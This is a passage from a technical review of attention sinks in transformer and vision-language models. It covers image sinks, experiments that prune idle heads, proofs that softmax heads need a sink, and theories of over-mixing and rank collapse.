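A vision-language model uses a vision encoder to turn an image into tokens, which a language model processes together with the text. Some image tokens become sinks in the language model, and either component could be the cause. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found that these tokens have massive activations in the same coordinates as the sinks of the underlying language model. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that the language model largely ignores the patches that had high norms in the encoder, and that its image sinks are nearly identical from one image to the next. However, Jiang and colleagues show examples from LLaVA-Llama-3-8B in which the encoder's high-norm patches do attract the language model's attention.

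*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with the same encoder but different language models. Image sinks received 2% of the attention within the image in one model and 24% in the other, so the language model has a large influence on how much attention they receive.

In seven models with strong image sinks, the sinks were the image tokens whose keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the key of the text's main sink. Zhang and colleagues used 20 images to test, in four of these models, whether this direction causes the sinks to receive so much attention. Removing it from the sinks' keys reduced their share of attention within the image to zero. Giving the text sink's key to eight random image tokens raised those tokens' share to between 91% and 97%, while a random key of the same length gave them at most 9%.

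They then removed image sinks in all layers by changing only this component of the key. If $\hat u$ is the direction of the text sink's key, the edit is

$$k_j\leftarrow k_j-\big(k_j\cdot\hat u-m\big)\,\hat u,$$

where $m$ is the median of $k\cdot\hat u$ over all image tokens. The sink's query and value stay the same.

The attention returned to the text sink instead of spreading over the image. In InternVL3.5-8B, the text sink's share of attention from the question rose from 44% to 65%. Accuracy changed by at most three points in the four models, and next-token probabilities barely changed. At the layer where the image sinks were strongest, they held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. Their value vectors were small, like that of the text sink.

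These results are consistent with attention to image sinks acting as a no-op, and are hard to explain if the model retrieves important information from those sinks. They don't show that the model could work without any sink, because the text sink is still available to receive the attention.

Most layers in Gemma-4 attend only to a window of recent tokens, and a large image pushes the usual text sink outside this window. A few image tokens then take 63% to 81% of the attention within the image. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted in the window, a third to a half of the question's attention in these layers moved back to the text. The image sinks therefore seem to substitute for the text sink. But they are not pure no-ops, because their value vectors are of ordinary length and editing their keys changes the model's output. They might store information about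 the image or add a constant. Replacing their values with averages over many images would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Giving the first token something to store

The causal mask prevents BOS from storing information about the prompt. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) lifted the mask for BOS at a single layer while the model read the prompt, so BOS could attend to every prompt token at that layer. All other tokens kept the usual mask.

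After the change, the BOS vector was enough to identify its prompt among 500 up to 68% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% by chance. With the same step-by-step prompt, average accuracy on four text benchmarks rose from 56.2% to 60.9% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 68.0% to 70.8% in Gemma-3-12B. Part of the gain may come from tuning, since Zhu and colleagues used held-out questions to choose the best layer for each model and benchmark.

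BOS also became a weaker sink once its vector depended on the prompt. Attention to it fell by 2 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 52 in Qwen3-VL-8B. This fits the evidence that a sink attracts attention through a nearly constant key. The higher scores could therefore come from the information in BOS or from the extra attention to other tokens. The information in BOS seems the more likely cause for Llama, where scores improved substantially but attention to BOS hardly changed. Giving BOS a summary of a different prompt would test this explanation.

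### Storage or a constant

The best evidence for storage is that high-norm patches and registers contain the class of the image, and that BOS can carry a summary of the prompt once the mask allows it, but this only shows what the tokens can hold. There is stronger evidence that unmodified networks rely on a constant, because researchers replaced the tokens' content and found almost no loss in Llama-2, OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. Those tests mostly measured next-word prediction, classification and segmentation, so a network could still use stored details, such as overall colour, in ways the tests would not detect. They also leave open whether the constant is useful as a vector that heads add to other tokens or only as a target for attention the heads don't need. In most of the vision-language models, the image sinks have small values, which favours the second explanation.

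## Experiments that switch off idle heads: how much capacity is spare

If attention to a sink is often a no-op, a head that attends almost only to a sink adds very little to the tokens' representations. Such a head could be surplus, or it could be useful only for some inputs. Researchers test this by switching heads off.

Researchers suspected that transformers have too many heads before they studied sinks in large language models. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) found in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* that they could remove a large percentage of a trained model's heads at test time without much loss in performance. Researchers later investigated whether the removable heads are the ones that attend to sinks.

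Without a sink, an idle head adds what *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) describes as useless noise, which makes predictions worse. Deleting the whole head adds no such noise, so a model can still work well after losing many of the heads that attend to its first token, even if it fails without that token.

### Scoring a head as inactive

Suppose that a head's sink, at position $s$, has a value vector of zero. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, rewrite the head's output as

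$$o_i=(1-A_{is})\sum_{j\neq s}\tilde A_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \tilde A_{ij}=\frac{A_{ij}}{1-A_{is}} .$$

The weights $\tilde A_{ij}$ sum to one over the other tokens, so the factor $1-A_{is}$ works like a gate on an ordinary attention output. With 95% of the attention on the sink, the output vector is 5% as long as it would be without the sink.

Attention to the first token is an obvious score for inactivity, but it ignores the length of the other value vectors. If a head gives 90% of its attention to a sink with a near-zero value vector, and the rest of its values average to a vector of length 20, its output has length about 2. A head without a sink whose values average to a vector of length 1 has an output of length 1. Scoring by attention would mark the first head as inactive, even though the second has the shorter output.

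*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares six scores, each with and without dividing by its average over the heads in the same layer, for a total of 12.

| Score | Formula for a text of $T$ tokens | Inactive if |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the first token | $\frac1T\sum_i A_{i1}$ | High |
| Entropy of attention | $\frac1T\sum_i\big(-\sum_j A_{ij}\log A_{ij}\big)$ | Low |
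| Length of the first value vector | $\lVert v_1\rVert$ | Low |
| Average length of value vectors | $\frac1T\sum_i\lVert v_i\rVert$ | Low |
| Length of the last output | $\lVert o_T\rVert$ | Low |
| Average length of outputs | $\frac1T\sum_i\lVert o_i\rVert$ | Low |

The scores classify different heads as inactive. Low entropy, for example, means that attention is concentrated on a few tokens, which is true of a head with a sink but also of a head that always copies from the previous word. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set each threshold so that about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B counted as inactive. Apart from the layer-adjusted version of first-token attention, every other score shared less than 19% of its selected heads with first-token attention. Unrelated scores would share about 10%.

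### How many heads are idle on a given input

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues then set the output of the selected heads to zero in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They selected the heads separately for each input and zeroed random heads for comparison. For most models, the layer-adjusted average norm of a head's output best identified the heads that could be removed.

The table gives the largest percentage of heads that could be zeroed while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. In each cell, the first figure comes from first-token attention and the second from the best of the other 11 scores. MMLU tests knowledge of academic subjects, PIQA tests physical common sense, and WinoGrande tests the ability to work out what a pronoun refers to. All three are multiple-choice.

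| Model | MMLU | PIQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6 / 17.1 | 0.0 / 17.9 | 6.9 / 17.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5 / 19.5 | 2.5 / 26.8 | 3.0 / 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3 / 7.5 | 0.0 / 28.7 | 6.6 / 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0 / 9.9 | 0.0 / 26.1 | 10.8 / 10.3 |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6 / 12.2 | 10.0 / 21.4 | 6.9 / 14.5 |

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that more than 12% of heads are inactive on average and that first-token attention misses most of them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to first-token attention, because it is compared with whichever of 11 scores worked best for each model and benchmark.

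First-token attention also measures the wrong position in some of these models. Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token as its sink, and OLMo-2 uses two sinks. Selecting 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on MMLU required lowering the threshold to 0.077, which let in heads that gave the first token as little as 8% of their attention. Zeroing such heads is weak evidence about heads with real sinks. A fairer score would add up the attention to every sink, as Fu and colleagues suggest.

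The experiment measures how often heads are idle, not how many heads the model could do without. The set of idle heads changes with each input, so the model might need every head at some point even if 12% of them are idle at any given time.

### Removing BOS-sink heads permanently

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed the same heads for all inputs. They ranked heads by their average attention to BOS on MMLU questions and removed the highest-ranked ones without retraining. The table shows results before and after they removed 12.5% of heads.

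| Measure | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight multiple-choice tests (%) | 64.8 / 64.1 | 67.3 / 66.9 | 64.9 / 64.3 |
| MMLU, one of the eight (%) | 59.7 / 59.4 | 65.3 / 63.4 | 70.1 / 69.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | 39.2 / 26.3 | 49.1 / 44.5 | 86.1 / 31.7 |
| HumanEval, programming (%) | 34.8 / 34.1 | 36.6 / 32.9 | 75.0 / 54.3 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions (%) | 60.5 / 58.8 | 70.4 / 63.4 | 44.2 / 37.6 |
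| Perplexity | 10.2 / 11.3 | 7.7 / 11.2 | 17.3 / 19.9 |

Removing these heads barely lowers accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but it costs Qwen3-4B nearly two thirds of its accuracy on GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution. Removing 25% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B raises perplexity to 20.6 and lowers MMLU accuracy to 52.4%. Removing 12.5% of the heads in the larger Gemma-3-12B does less damage, lowering GSM8K accuracy only from 71.5% to 66.7%.

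BOS attention is still a better guide to which heads to prune than the two standard criteria that Sok and colleagues tested. One removes the heads with the smallest weights, and the other, Wanda-SP, also takes the size of the activations into account. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored 1.7% after pruning by weights and 18.8% after pruning with Wanda-SP. However, Wanda-SP did better than BOS attention on perplexity and TriviaQA in both Llama and Qwen.

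The comparison lacks a control for depth. Heads with strong BOS sinks are concentrated in the deeper layers, which earlier studies had found easier to prune. Removing random heads from the same layers would show how much the sink itself predicts whether a head can be removed. In the closest test, Sok and colleagues removed whole layers, including the feed-forward networks. Choosing layers by BOS attention worked better than removing the deepest ones in three models but worse in Llama-3.1-8B, where average multiple-choice accuracy was 39.0% when layers were chosen by BOS attention and 42.6% when the deepest were removed.

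### A head that is idle on prose and active on code

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* describes a head in Llama-2-7B that would appear surplus if tested only on prose. On Wikipedia articles, head 25 of layer 16 (counting from zero) attends mostly to the sink, and setting its output to zero barely changes the model's loss. On computer code from GitHub, the head attends to other tokens, and zeroing it makes the model's predictions significantly worse. The paper reports that many other heads also switch between active and dormant, though the conditions are harder to describe. It had predicted this switching from a toy task in which a head is needed only after certain tokens.

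Other evidence suggests that some heads are idle much more consistently. Fu and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model in which activity was concentrated in the same few heads on every dataset they checked. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that the proportion of inactive heads in each layer was similar across their three benchmarks when they used output length to identify inactive heads. But different heads in a layer could be idle on each benchmark even if the proportion stayed the same, and none of the three benchmarks is mainly about code.

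Many heads also perform more than one type of operation. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* classified the attention that Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads give to non-sink tokens by type of operation. In the median head, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of this attention. A third of the heads accounted for half of the attention to non-sink tokens, so it is unevenly distributed but far from confined to a small group. A benchmark that needs only one of a head's operations can't show whether the model could lose the others.

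### Why narrow benchmarks overstate redundancy

The estimate of redundancy depends on the benchmark. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero 7.5% of Qwen2.5-7B's heads on MMLU and 28.7% on PIQA. Each benchmark tests only some of a model's abilities, so heads that serve its other abilities look spare. Sok and colleagues may have made this problem worse by using MMLU questions to choose which heads to delete, since heads that are idle on those questions could be active in the middle of a long calculation.

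Multiple-choice tests also make questions easier by listing the right answer among the options. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, set half of the weights in Qwen3-8B to zero and tested it on the same questions in multiple-choice and free-answer formats. Of the questions that the original model got right in both formats, the pruned model still picked the right option but could no longer produce the answer for 39% in Swahili and 12% in English. In these cases, the first token of the right answer had typically dropped to third or fourth place in the model's ranking, which is enough to change what it writes. Wen and colleagues removed individual weights rather than heads, but a multiple-choice test could hide damage from head removal in the same way.

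The chance of a fatal mistake also grows with the length of the answer. Suppose pruning causes such a mistake at one token in 200. A one-token answer would nearly always avoid it, but a 200-token solution would do so only about 37% of the time. This could explain much of Qwen3-4B's drop on GSM8K even if the deleted heads mattered only slightly at each step. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test generated text and that zeroing one wrongly chosen head could ruin the rest of an answer.

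Another weakness of removing one head at a time is that other heads can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one layer of attention heads was switched off, a later layer appeared to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation for individual heads too, although it was incomplete and noisy. If either of two heads can do a job, only removing both does harm. Sok and colleagues found that removing any single head with high BOS attention hardly affected MMLU accuracy, but this doesn't establish that the model could lose all of them.

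Zeroing can also make a model look less redundant than it is, as it did in the tests on registers. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats replacement with zeros, averages or values from another input as different doses of one intervention. Both pruning studies used only zeros, so they could have missed redundant heads that supply just a constant.

### Putting idle heads to work

Another test for spare capacity is to train the model to use it. Fu and colleagues calculated each head's average gate, $1-A_{is}$, and added a penalty to the training loss when these averages differed widely within a layer. They trained nine pairs of models with and without the penalty, at three sizes up to two billion parameters and with three kinds of attention. In each pair, the model trained with the penalty predicted unseen text better and had an average benchmark score 0.15 to 1.40 points higher.

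The gains suggest that idle heads waste some capacity, but not much. In the two-billion-parameter model with standard attention, the penalty lowered the loss by 0.0045 bits per byte. Going from one to two billion parameters, with twice the training data, lowered it by 0.0348, about eight times as much. The penalty might also help for reasons other than putting idle heads to use.

Heads became unevenly active even in models with gated attention, where a head can be idle without a sink. The imbalance appeared earliest in training in those models. The softmax constraint can explain why an idle head attends to a sink, but it can't be the only reason so many heads are idle.

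### Spare heads, positions and dimensions

A network can have spare heads without having spare positions or dimensions, so each needs its own evidence. To show that heads are spare, researchers would have to remove the same heads permanently and find little loss on a wide range of tasks, including code, other languages and long answers. The loss should also be smaller than the loss from removing randomly chosen heads at the same depth. So far, there is good evidence that many heads are idle on any given input, but the evidence that a fixed set can be removed comes mostly from multiple-choice tests.

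A position is spare if the network can overwrite what its token represents without losing anything it needs. The BOS token is the simplest case because it has no content to lose. An image patch that resembles its neighbours may be spare, and *SinkPruner* (2026) shows that high-norm image tokens in vision-language models also lie mostly in repetitive background. But the decisive test is to restore the patch's ordinary role and see whether the network improves. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, moving the outliers of DINOv2-L to an extra token improved object discovery but not classification, so the patches were spare only for classification. *DINOv3* likewise treats outliers in the sky and other empty areas as a defect that harms performance.

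Spare dimensions are coordinates or directions that carry nothing the network needs. There is less evidence for them, and it concerns particular uses. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) argues that some dimensions of queries and keys are useless for attention over long distances. Rotary embedding rotates pairs of query and key coordinates according to position, and the first pairs turn fastest. If a pair turns by one radian per token, its contribution to the score changes sign when the distance between two tokens changes by about three. A head that must find the same information at many distances can't rely on that pair. In a small controlled experiment, the trained vectors made little use of such dimensions. They could still be useful for attending to nearby tokens, where the exact distance matters.

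Dimensions can also look unused when they are not. The final matrix of a language model, which turns vectors into scores for each possible next word, is almost insensitive to some directions. Signals in these directions barely affect the predicted word directly, but *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) found that they are essential for attention sinks in Llama 2, because the heads use them to find the sink.

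## Proofs that a softmax head needs a sink to do nothing

Many heads are idle on any given input, and a head could be idle without a sink if its value vectors cancelled or its output matrix discarded them. A proof that a sink is necessary has to rule out these alternatives, and the only such proof so far is for a small artificial task.

### How high a sink's score must be

Suppose a sink has score $z$ and $n$ other keys have score 0. The sink's share of the attention is $p=e^z/(e^z+n)$, so the score it needs for a given share is

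$$z=\ln n+\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With 999 other keys and a target of 99%, this gives a gap of $6.9+4.6=11.5$. Only the gap matters, so a head can also reach the target by lowering the other 999 scores.

The required gap in scores grows with the logarithm of the text's length. If the scores stay the same, a sink that holds 99% of the attention in a 1,000-token text holds only about half in a 100,000-token text. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that a trained model with a fixed vocabulary must eventually spread out its attention as the input grows, because it can produce only a limited range of scores. A sink can therefore keep a head inactive only up to some text length.

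### A sink token as a term in the denominator

Write $z_{ij}$ for the score that token $i$ gives token $j$. If the sink, at position $s$, has a value vector of zero, the head's output is

$$o_i=\frac{\sum_{j\neq s}e^{z_{ij}}\,v_j}{e^{z_{is}}+\sum_{j\neq s}e^{z_{ij}}}.$$

The sink adds nothing to the numerator and one positive number to the denominator, so a designer could delete the token, add that number there directly, and get the same output.

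Miller proposed a version of this in 2023, known as off-by-one softmax, which fixes the number at 1:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{1+\sum_l e^{z_{il}}}.$$

Xiao and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to putting a token with an all-zero key and value in front of the text. A zero key always gives a score of 0, and $e^0=1$.

The extra term makes the overall level of the scores matter, so four keys with scores of −10 get almost no weight, as in sigmoid attention. But the term is fixed, so its share of the weight shrinks as the text gets longer. With 999 keys at a score of 0, the term gets 0.1% of the weight, and the head would have to lower all 999 scores to −11.5 to raise that to 99%.

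A learned sink logit removes this difficulty by replacing the 1 with $e^b$, where training sets $b$ separately for each head. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes such a term in every attention head of two open-weight language models and says that it lets a head attend to no token. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that these models append $b$ to the scores, apply the softmax, and discard $b$'s probability without rescaling the rest. According to Su and colleagues, the language model MiMo-V2-Flash also uses a learned sink logit.

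A learned sink logit does not fully replace a sink token. The logit $b$ is the same for every query, whereas the score of a BOS token can vary with the query, but the head can compensate by shifting its scores for the real tokens. A sink logit also has no value vector, so it cannot supply a fixed bias, and the head cannot compensate for that. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) hypothesizes that this is why the smaller gpt-oss model still has massive activations at BOS.

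### A head that responds to apostrophes

One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a language model from Google, shows why a head might need a no-op. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) found that in this head, a token attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to BOS. In "I'm", for example, "m" attends to the apostrophe.

In the text they examined, BOS has a score of about 2, an apostrophe just before the current token about 7, and all other tokens between roughly 0 and −12. That apostrophe therefore gets about $e^5\approx148$ times the weight of BOS. Without it, BOS gets more weight than any other token.

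Much of the preference for BOS comes from a single pair of query and key coordinates that rotary embedding turns very slowly. After scaling, this pair adds about 1.6 to the score of BOS and subtracts about 5.3 from the score of any other token. It turns only about a quarter circle over Gemma's 8,000-token context, so its effect is fairly stable across that range. Faster-turning pairs detect whether the apostrophe is exactly one position back.

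Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, compare the head to an "if-else" statement. They found that BOS has the head's shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so attending to BOS is an approximate no-op. They also expect the mechanism to weaken in long texts. If 1,000 irrelevant tokens each had a score of −6, for instance, they would together take a quarter of the attention from BOS. They argue more broadly that sinks also limit how much tokens mix.

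### A task that requires silence

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) turns this behaviour into a task simple enough for a proof. Each input is a sequence of vectors. Three coordinates of each vector flag it as BOS, the trigger or an ordinary token. The remaining coordinates hold random content, except in BOS, where they are zero. Each sequence contains one trigger, at a random position after BOS.

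At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far, including the trigger but not BOS. At every other position it must output zero. For the sequence BOS, $a$, $b$, $T$, $c$, where $T$ is the trigger, the correct outputs are

$$0,\quad 0,\quad 0,\quad \tfrac13(a+b+T),\quad 0.$$

The error is the largest mistake at any position in any possible sequence, so a model can't do well by being right on average.

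A softmax head can solve the task as closely as one likes by using BOS as a sink. BOS gets a value vector of zero, a very high score from ordinary tokens and a very low score from the trigger. Ran-Milo's first theorem establishes that a single attention layer with one head has no other way. For any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, there is an error level $\eta$ such that every model with an error of at most $\eta$ satisfies

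$$A_{i1}\ge 1-\varepsilon\quad\text{at every non-trigger position } i$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the inputs. The level $\eta$ also depends on the length of the sequence, the number of coordinates and the distribution of the content.

### Why the head has no alternative

The proof relies on a head giving each token a single value vector, whichever position attends to it. If a silent position attends to a content token, that token's value vector must be close to zero. But the trigger has to pass on the same token's content, so the value vector can't be close to zero.

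Let $Vx$ be the vector that the head adds for token $x$ at full weight, with the value and output matrices combined. For the positions before the trigger, the argument goes as follows:

1. BOS can attend only to itself and must output zero, so $V$ maps BOS to a vector of length at most $\eta$.
2. In a sequence that starts with BOS and an ordinary token $x$, the second position must also output zero. The weight it gives $x$, multiplied by the length of $Vx$, is therefore at most $2\eta$. Adding more tokens to a softmax can only lower the weight on $x$, so the bound also holds in longer sequences. A similar argument gives a bound of $4\eta$ when one ordinary token attends to another.
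3. Suppose that BOS is not a sink. Then, in some fixed fraction of sequences, a silent position gives some ordinary token $x$ a weight of at least $\gamma$. It follows that $Vx$ has length at most $4\eta/\gamma$. With $\eta=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the limit is 0.008.
4. Because the content is random and continuous, the tokens with such short value vectors must include two, $x$ and $x'$, that differ in only one content coordinate and by at least some fixed amount. Say the difference is 0.5.
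5. Now put each of them between BOS and the trigger $T$. The correct outputs at the trigger, $\tfrac12(x+T)$ and $\tfrac12(x'+T)$, differ by 0.25. But $x$ and $x'$ can each contribute at most 0.008. Replacing one with the other may also change how much weight the trigger gives itself, but this only moves the output along the direction of $VT$. With at least two content coordinates to choose from, the proof can pick one that doesn't lie along that direction. The head therefore cannot produce both outputs, which is a contradiction.

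Positions after the trigger cannot use it as a sink in place of BOS. A trigger directly after BOS must output its own vector, so $VT$ has to be long. Because $VT$ is long, later positions must give the trigger almost no weight. Ran-Milo then moves the trigger to the end of the sequence, which turns this case into the previous one.

### Several layers

The second theorem covers a stack of attention layers and is much weaker. It guarantees a sink in at least one layer, at one or more of the silent positions after BOS, but does not determine which layer or how many positions.

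The proof also becomes less informative as the model gets deeper. If no layer has a sink, the second token keeps at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its attention on itself in each of $D$ layers, so at least $\varepsilon^D$ of its original content remains. The proof works only if the model's error is well below that amount. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the amount is 0.0001 for four layers and $10^{-32}$ for 32 layers, and no trained language model comes close to that second level of precision. The proof is therefore not very informative at realistic depths, though a tighter one might do better.

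The layers in the theorem are also pure attention, without a residual stream or feed-forward networks. A feed-forward network would give the model a way to solve the task without a sink. The head could give equal weight to all tokens except BOS at every position and write the average into coordinates that nothing else uses. A feed-forward network could then check the trigger flag, copy the average to the output if the flag is on, and erase it otherwise. For content between −1 and 1, a few units per coordinate are enough, because for a flag $t$ of 0 or 1 and an average $a$,

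$$\max(0,\;a-1+2t)-t=\begin{cases}a & t=1\\ 0 & t=0.\end{cases}$$

This solution avoids a sink by using additional coordinates and feed-forward units. The theorem therefore shows that a sink is necessary when attention alone must suppress the output, but not when a full transformer block can do so.

Ran-Milo's experiments add residual connections to the models with several layers. He trained models on sequences of 16 tokens until the largest error in a batch was below 0.01. In 1,000 test sequences, a single softmax head put nearly all its attention on BOS at every silent position, with almost no variation. In a model with two layers of two heads, every head had a sink. In a model with four layers of four heads, some heads had none, and one head in the last layer gave BOS almost no attention. These results fit the theorems, but also the weaker claim that a sink is the easiest solution for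 training to find.

### Designs that escape the proof

ReLU attention solves the same task without a sink. It replaces the softmax with $\max(0,z)$, so a weight is exactly zero whenever its score is zero or negative. Ran-Milo's construction uses the score

$$z_{ij}=t_i\,(t_j+r_j),$$

where $t$ is the trigger flag and $r$ is the flag for ordinary tokens. At a silent position $t_i=0$, so all weights and the output are zero. At the trigger, every token except BOS has a score of 1. Dividing by the number of these tokens gives the exact average, and BOS gets no attention at any position. The division is part of the design, because ReLU weights don't form an average by themselves. Trained ReLU models also solved the task with almost no attention to BOS.

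The proof uses only two properties of softmax, so it covers any attention mechanism that has both:

- **Normalization:** the weights that a position gives to the visible tokens add up to at least some fixed positive number.
- **Monotonicity:** adding another token never increases the weight on an existing one.

| Design | Normalization | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Holds | Holds |
| ReLU or sigmoid attention | Fails, because all weights can be near zero | Holds |
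| Off-by-one softmax or learned sink logit | Fails for real tokens, because the extra term can take almost all the weight | Holds |
| Clipped softmax | Fails, because clipping can set all weights to zero | Holds |
| Gated attention | Fails once the weights include the gate's factor | Holds |
| Softmax with scores multiplied by the logarithm of the text's length | Holds | Can fail |

How the result applies to the sink logit depends on whether the extra term counts as a token. If it does, the weights again add up to one, and the term replaces BOS as the null destination for the head's attention, though this destination is no longer a position in the text.

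The design in the last row falls outside the proof but still requires the weights to sum to one. Suppose two keys have scores of 2 and 0. Multiplying the scores by $\ln 2$ gives the higher one a weight of 0.80. When a third key with score 0 arrives, the multiplier rises to $\ln 3$ and that weight increases to 0.82. This violates monotonicity, so the theorem no longer applies, but an idle head must still distribute its weight among the keys.

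### How training arrives at a sink

Ran-Milo's theorems describe what a successful model must look like, but not how training produces it. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* studies training in a similar task called Bigram-Backcopy. Each sequence is a BOS token followed by characters. Usually, the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare's text. But if the current character is a trigger ("t", "e" or a space), the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger.

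In a transformer with one layer and one head, the feed-forward network learns to predict ordinary characters and the head learns to copy. The head attends to the previous character at trigger characters and to BOS, which has the shortest value vector, at all others. Switching off the head ruins the copying but doesn't affect the ordinary predictions.

To explain how the sink forms, the paper analyses a simplified model in which the feed-forward network already predicts ordinary characters perfectly. Anything the head adds at these characters then makes the prediction worse. Two effects reinforce each other:

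- If BOS has a small value vector, moving attention to it reduces the unwanted output, so training raises its score.
- If BOS already receives most of the attention, its own value vector becomes the main source of unwanted output, so training shrinks it.

In this model, a sink token's short value vector and the attention to it reinforce each other, so neither has to come first. The same may be true of [SEP] in BERT, where measurements on the trained network left open which came first.

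With the value vector held fixed, the score of BOS grows like $\tfrac12\ln t$, where $t$ is training time. As the score rises, there is less to gain from raising it further, so each additional point takes about seven times as long as the last. In theory, the score never stops growing, like the outliers in BERT. In the full one-layer model, the error was close to its minimum after 1,000 steps, but the score of BOS kept rising until about 100,000 steps. In checkpoints of the language model OLMo, BOS's value vector shrank as predicted, but the evidence for logarithmic growth of the score was inconclusive. When the researchers replaced softmax with ReLU in the one-layer model, it learned both parts of the task within 200 steps and formed no sink.

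The simplified model also has solutions without a strong sink. The value vector of BOS can exactly cancel the average of the other tokens, even when BOS gets little attention. This works because the analysis assumes that every sequence contains each character the same number of times, so the average never changes. In real sequences the average varies, so a fixed vector can't cancel it. The random content in Ran-Milo's proof also rules out this cancellation. The simplified model therefore explains why training favours a sink, and Ran-Milo's proof identifies conditions under which the alternatives fail.

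### From one task to language

A head in a language model may not need an output as close to zero as Ran-Milo's task requires. If 1,000 value vectors of equal length point in independent random directions, their average is only about 3% as long as each vector, so a head could come close to a no-op by spreading its attention evenly. But Peng and colleagues' measurements in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B suggest that real value vectors share a component that averaging doesn't remove. Spreading attention evenly would therefore bring such a head's output only part of the way to zero.

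The task also requires the head to pass on the content of every token, whereas many real heads may transmit only a few features. If a feature appears in one token out of 1,000, the head's value vectors for the other 999 can be close to zero without any loss. Attention spread evenly over all the tokens would then deliver only a thousandth of the signal, so such a head needs a sink much less. The theorem applies most directly to heads that copy or average information that nearly all tokens carry.

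Another simplification is that the task supplies a BOS token with its own flag and no content. Without one, a single softmax head couldn't solve the task. The first position would hold an ordinary token that can attend only to itself and must output zero, so $V$ would have to map every ordinary token to nearly zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover language models that work without BOS by turning an ordinary first token into a null token.

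Ran-Milo argues that penalizing attention to BOS could damage heads of this kind or cause the network to create an equivalent sink elsewhere. This follows if a head must be almost silent unless triggered, must pass on rich content when triggered, and has no help from a feed-forward network. Gemma's apostrophe head and the Llama-2-7B head that is active on code but idle on prose both switch on and off depending on the input. But researchers have not established how many of a language model's heads meet all three conditions, or how much worse the model's predictions would be if those heads were only approximately silent.

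## The theory that sinks limit the mixing of information

Ran-Milo's proof concerns a single head that must output nothing at most positions, while Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues consider the whole network. A large language model applies attention dozens of times to texts of thousands of tokens, each time adding an average of the other tokens to every token. Even if no single head does noticeable harm, a small amount of averaging in each layer could leave the final vectors too similar to carry separate information. The researchers call this over-mixing and argue that deep models need a way to limit it. Sinks do this while still allowing a head to attend elsewhere when another token is relevant. On this view, sinks should become more common as models get deeper and texts get longer.

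### Three ways to lose information

The theory draws on three earlier ideas. In rank collapse, the vectors of all the tokens in a text converge to one vector. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, measure how far a network is from this state by

$$\mu(X)=\Big\|X-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}X\Big\|_F,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the $n$ token vectors. This is the square root of the summed squared distances between the tokens and their average, so it is zero when all tokens are identical. They prove that in a network made only of attention layers, $\mu$ shrinks exponentially with depth, with or without a causal mask. Suppose that every token gives at least 10% of its attention to the first token and that the value matrices preserve lengths. Any two outputs then have 10% of their content in common, so the largest distance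 between tokens shrinks by at least 10% per layer. After 32 layers, at most 3% of it remains. Graph neural networks suffer from a similar problem, known as over-smoothing.

In representational collapse, different texts end up with nearly the same final vector. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) compares a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token. It proves that the final vectors of the two sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow, provided that information about position fades with distance. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, the model can't tell the two apart beyond some length. In Gemma 7B, two strings of ones that differed in length by one digit nearly reached this limit at about 50 digits. A comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart. The 2025 paper by Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues uses "representational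 collapse" for a related condition, in which the last two tokens of one text have nearly the same vector. Rank collapse implies this condition, but the last two tokens can also have similar vectors when the other tokens do not.

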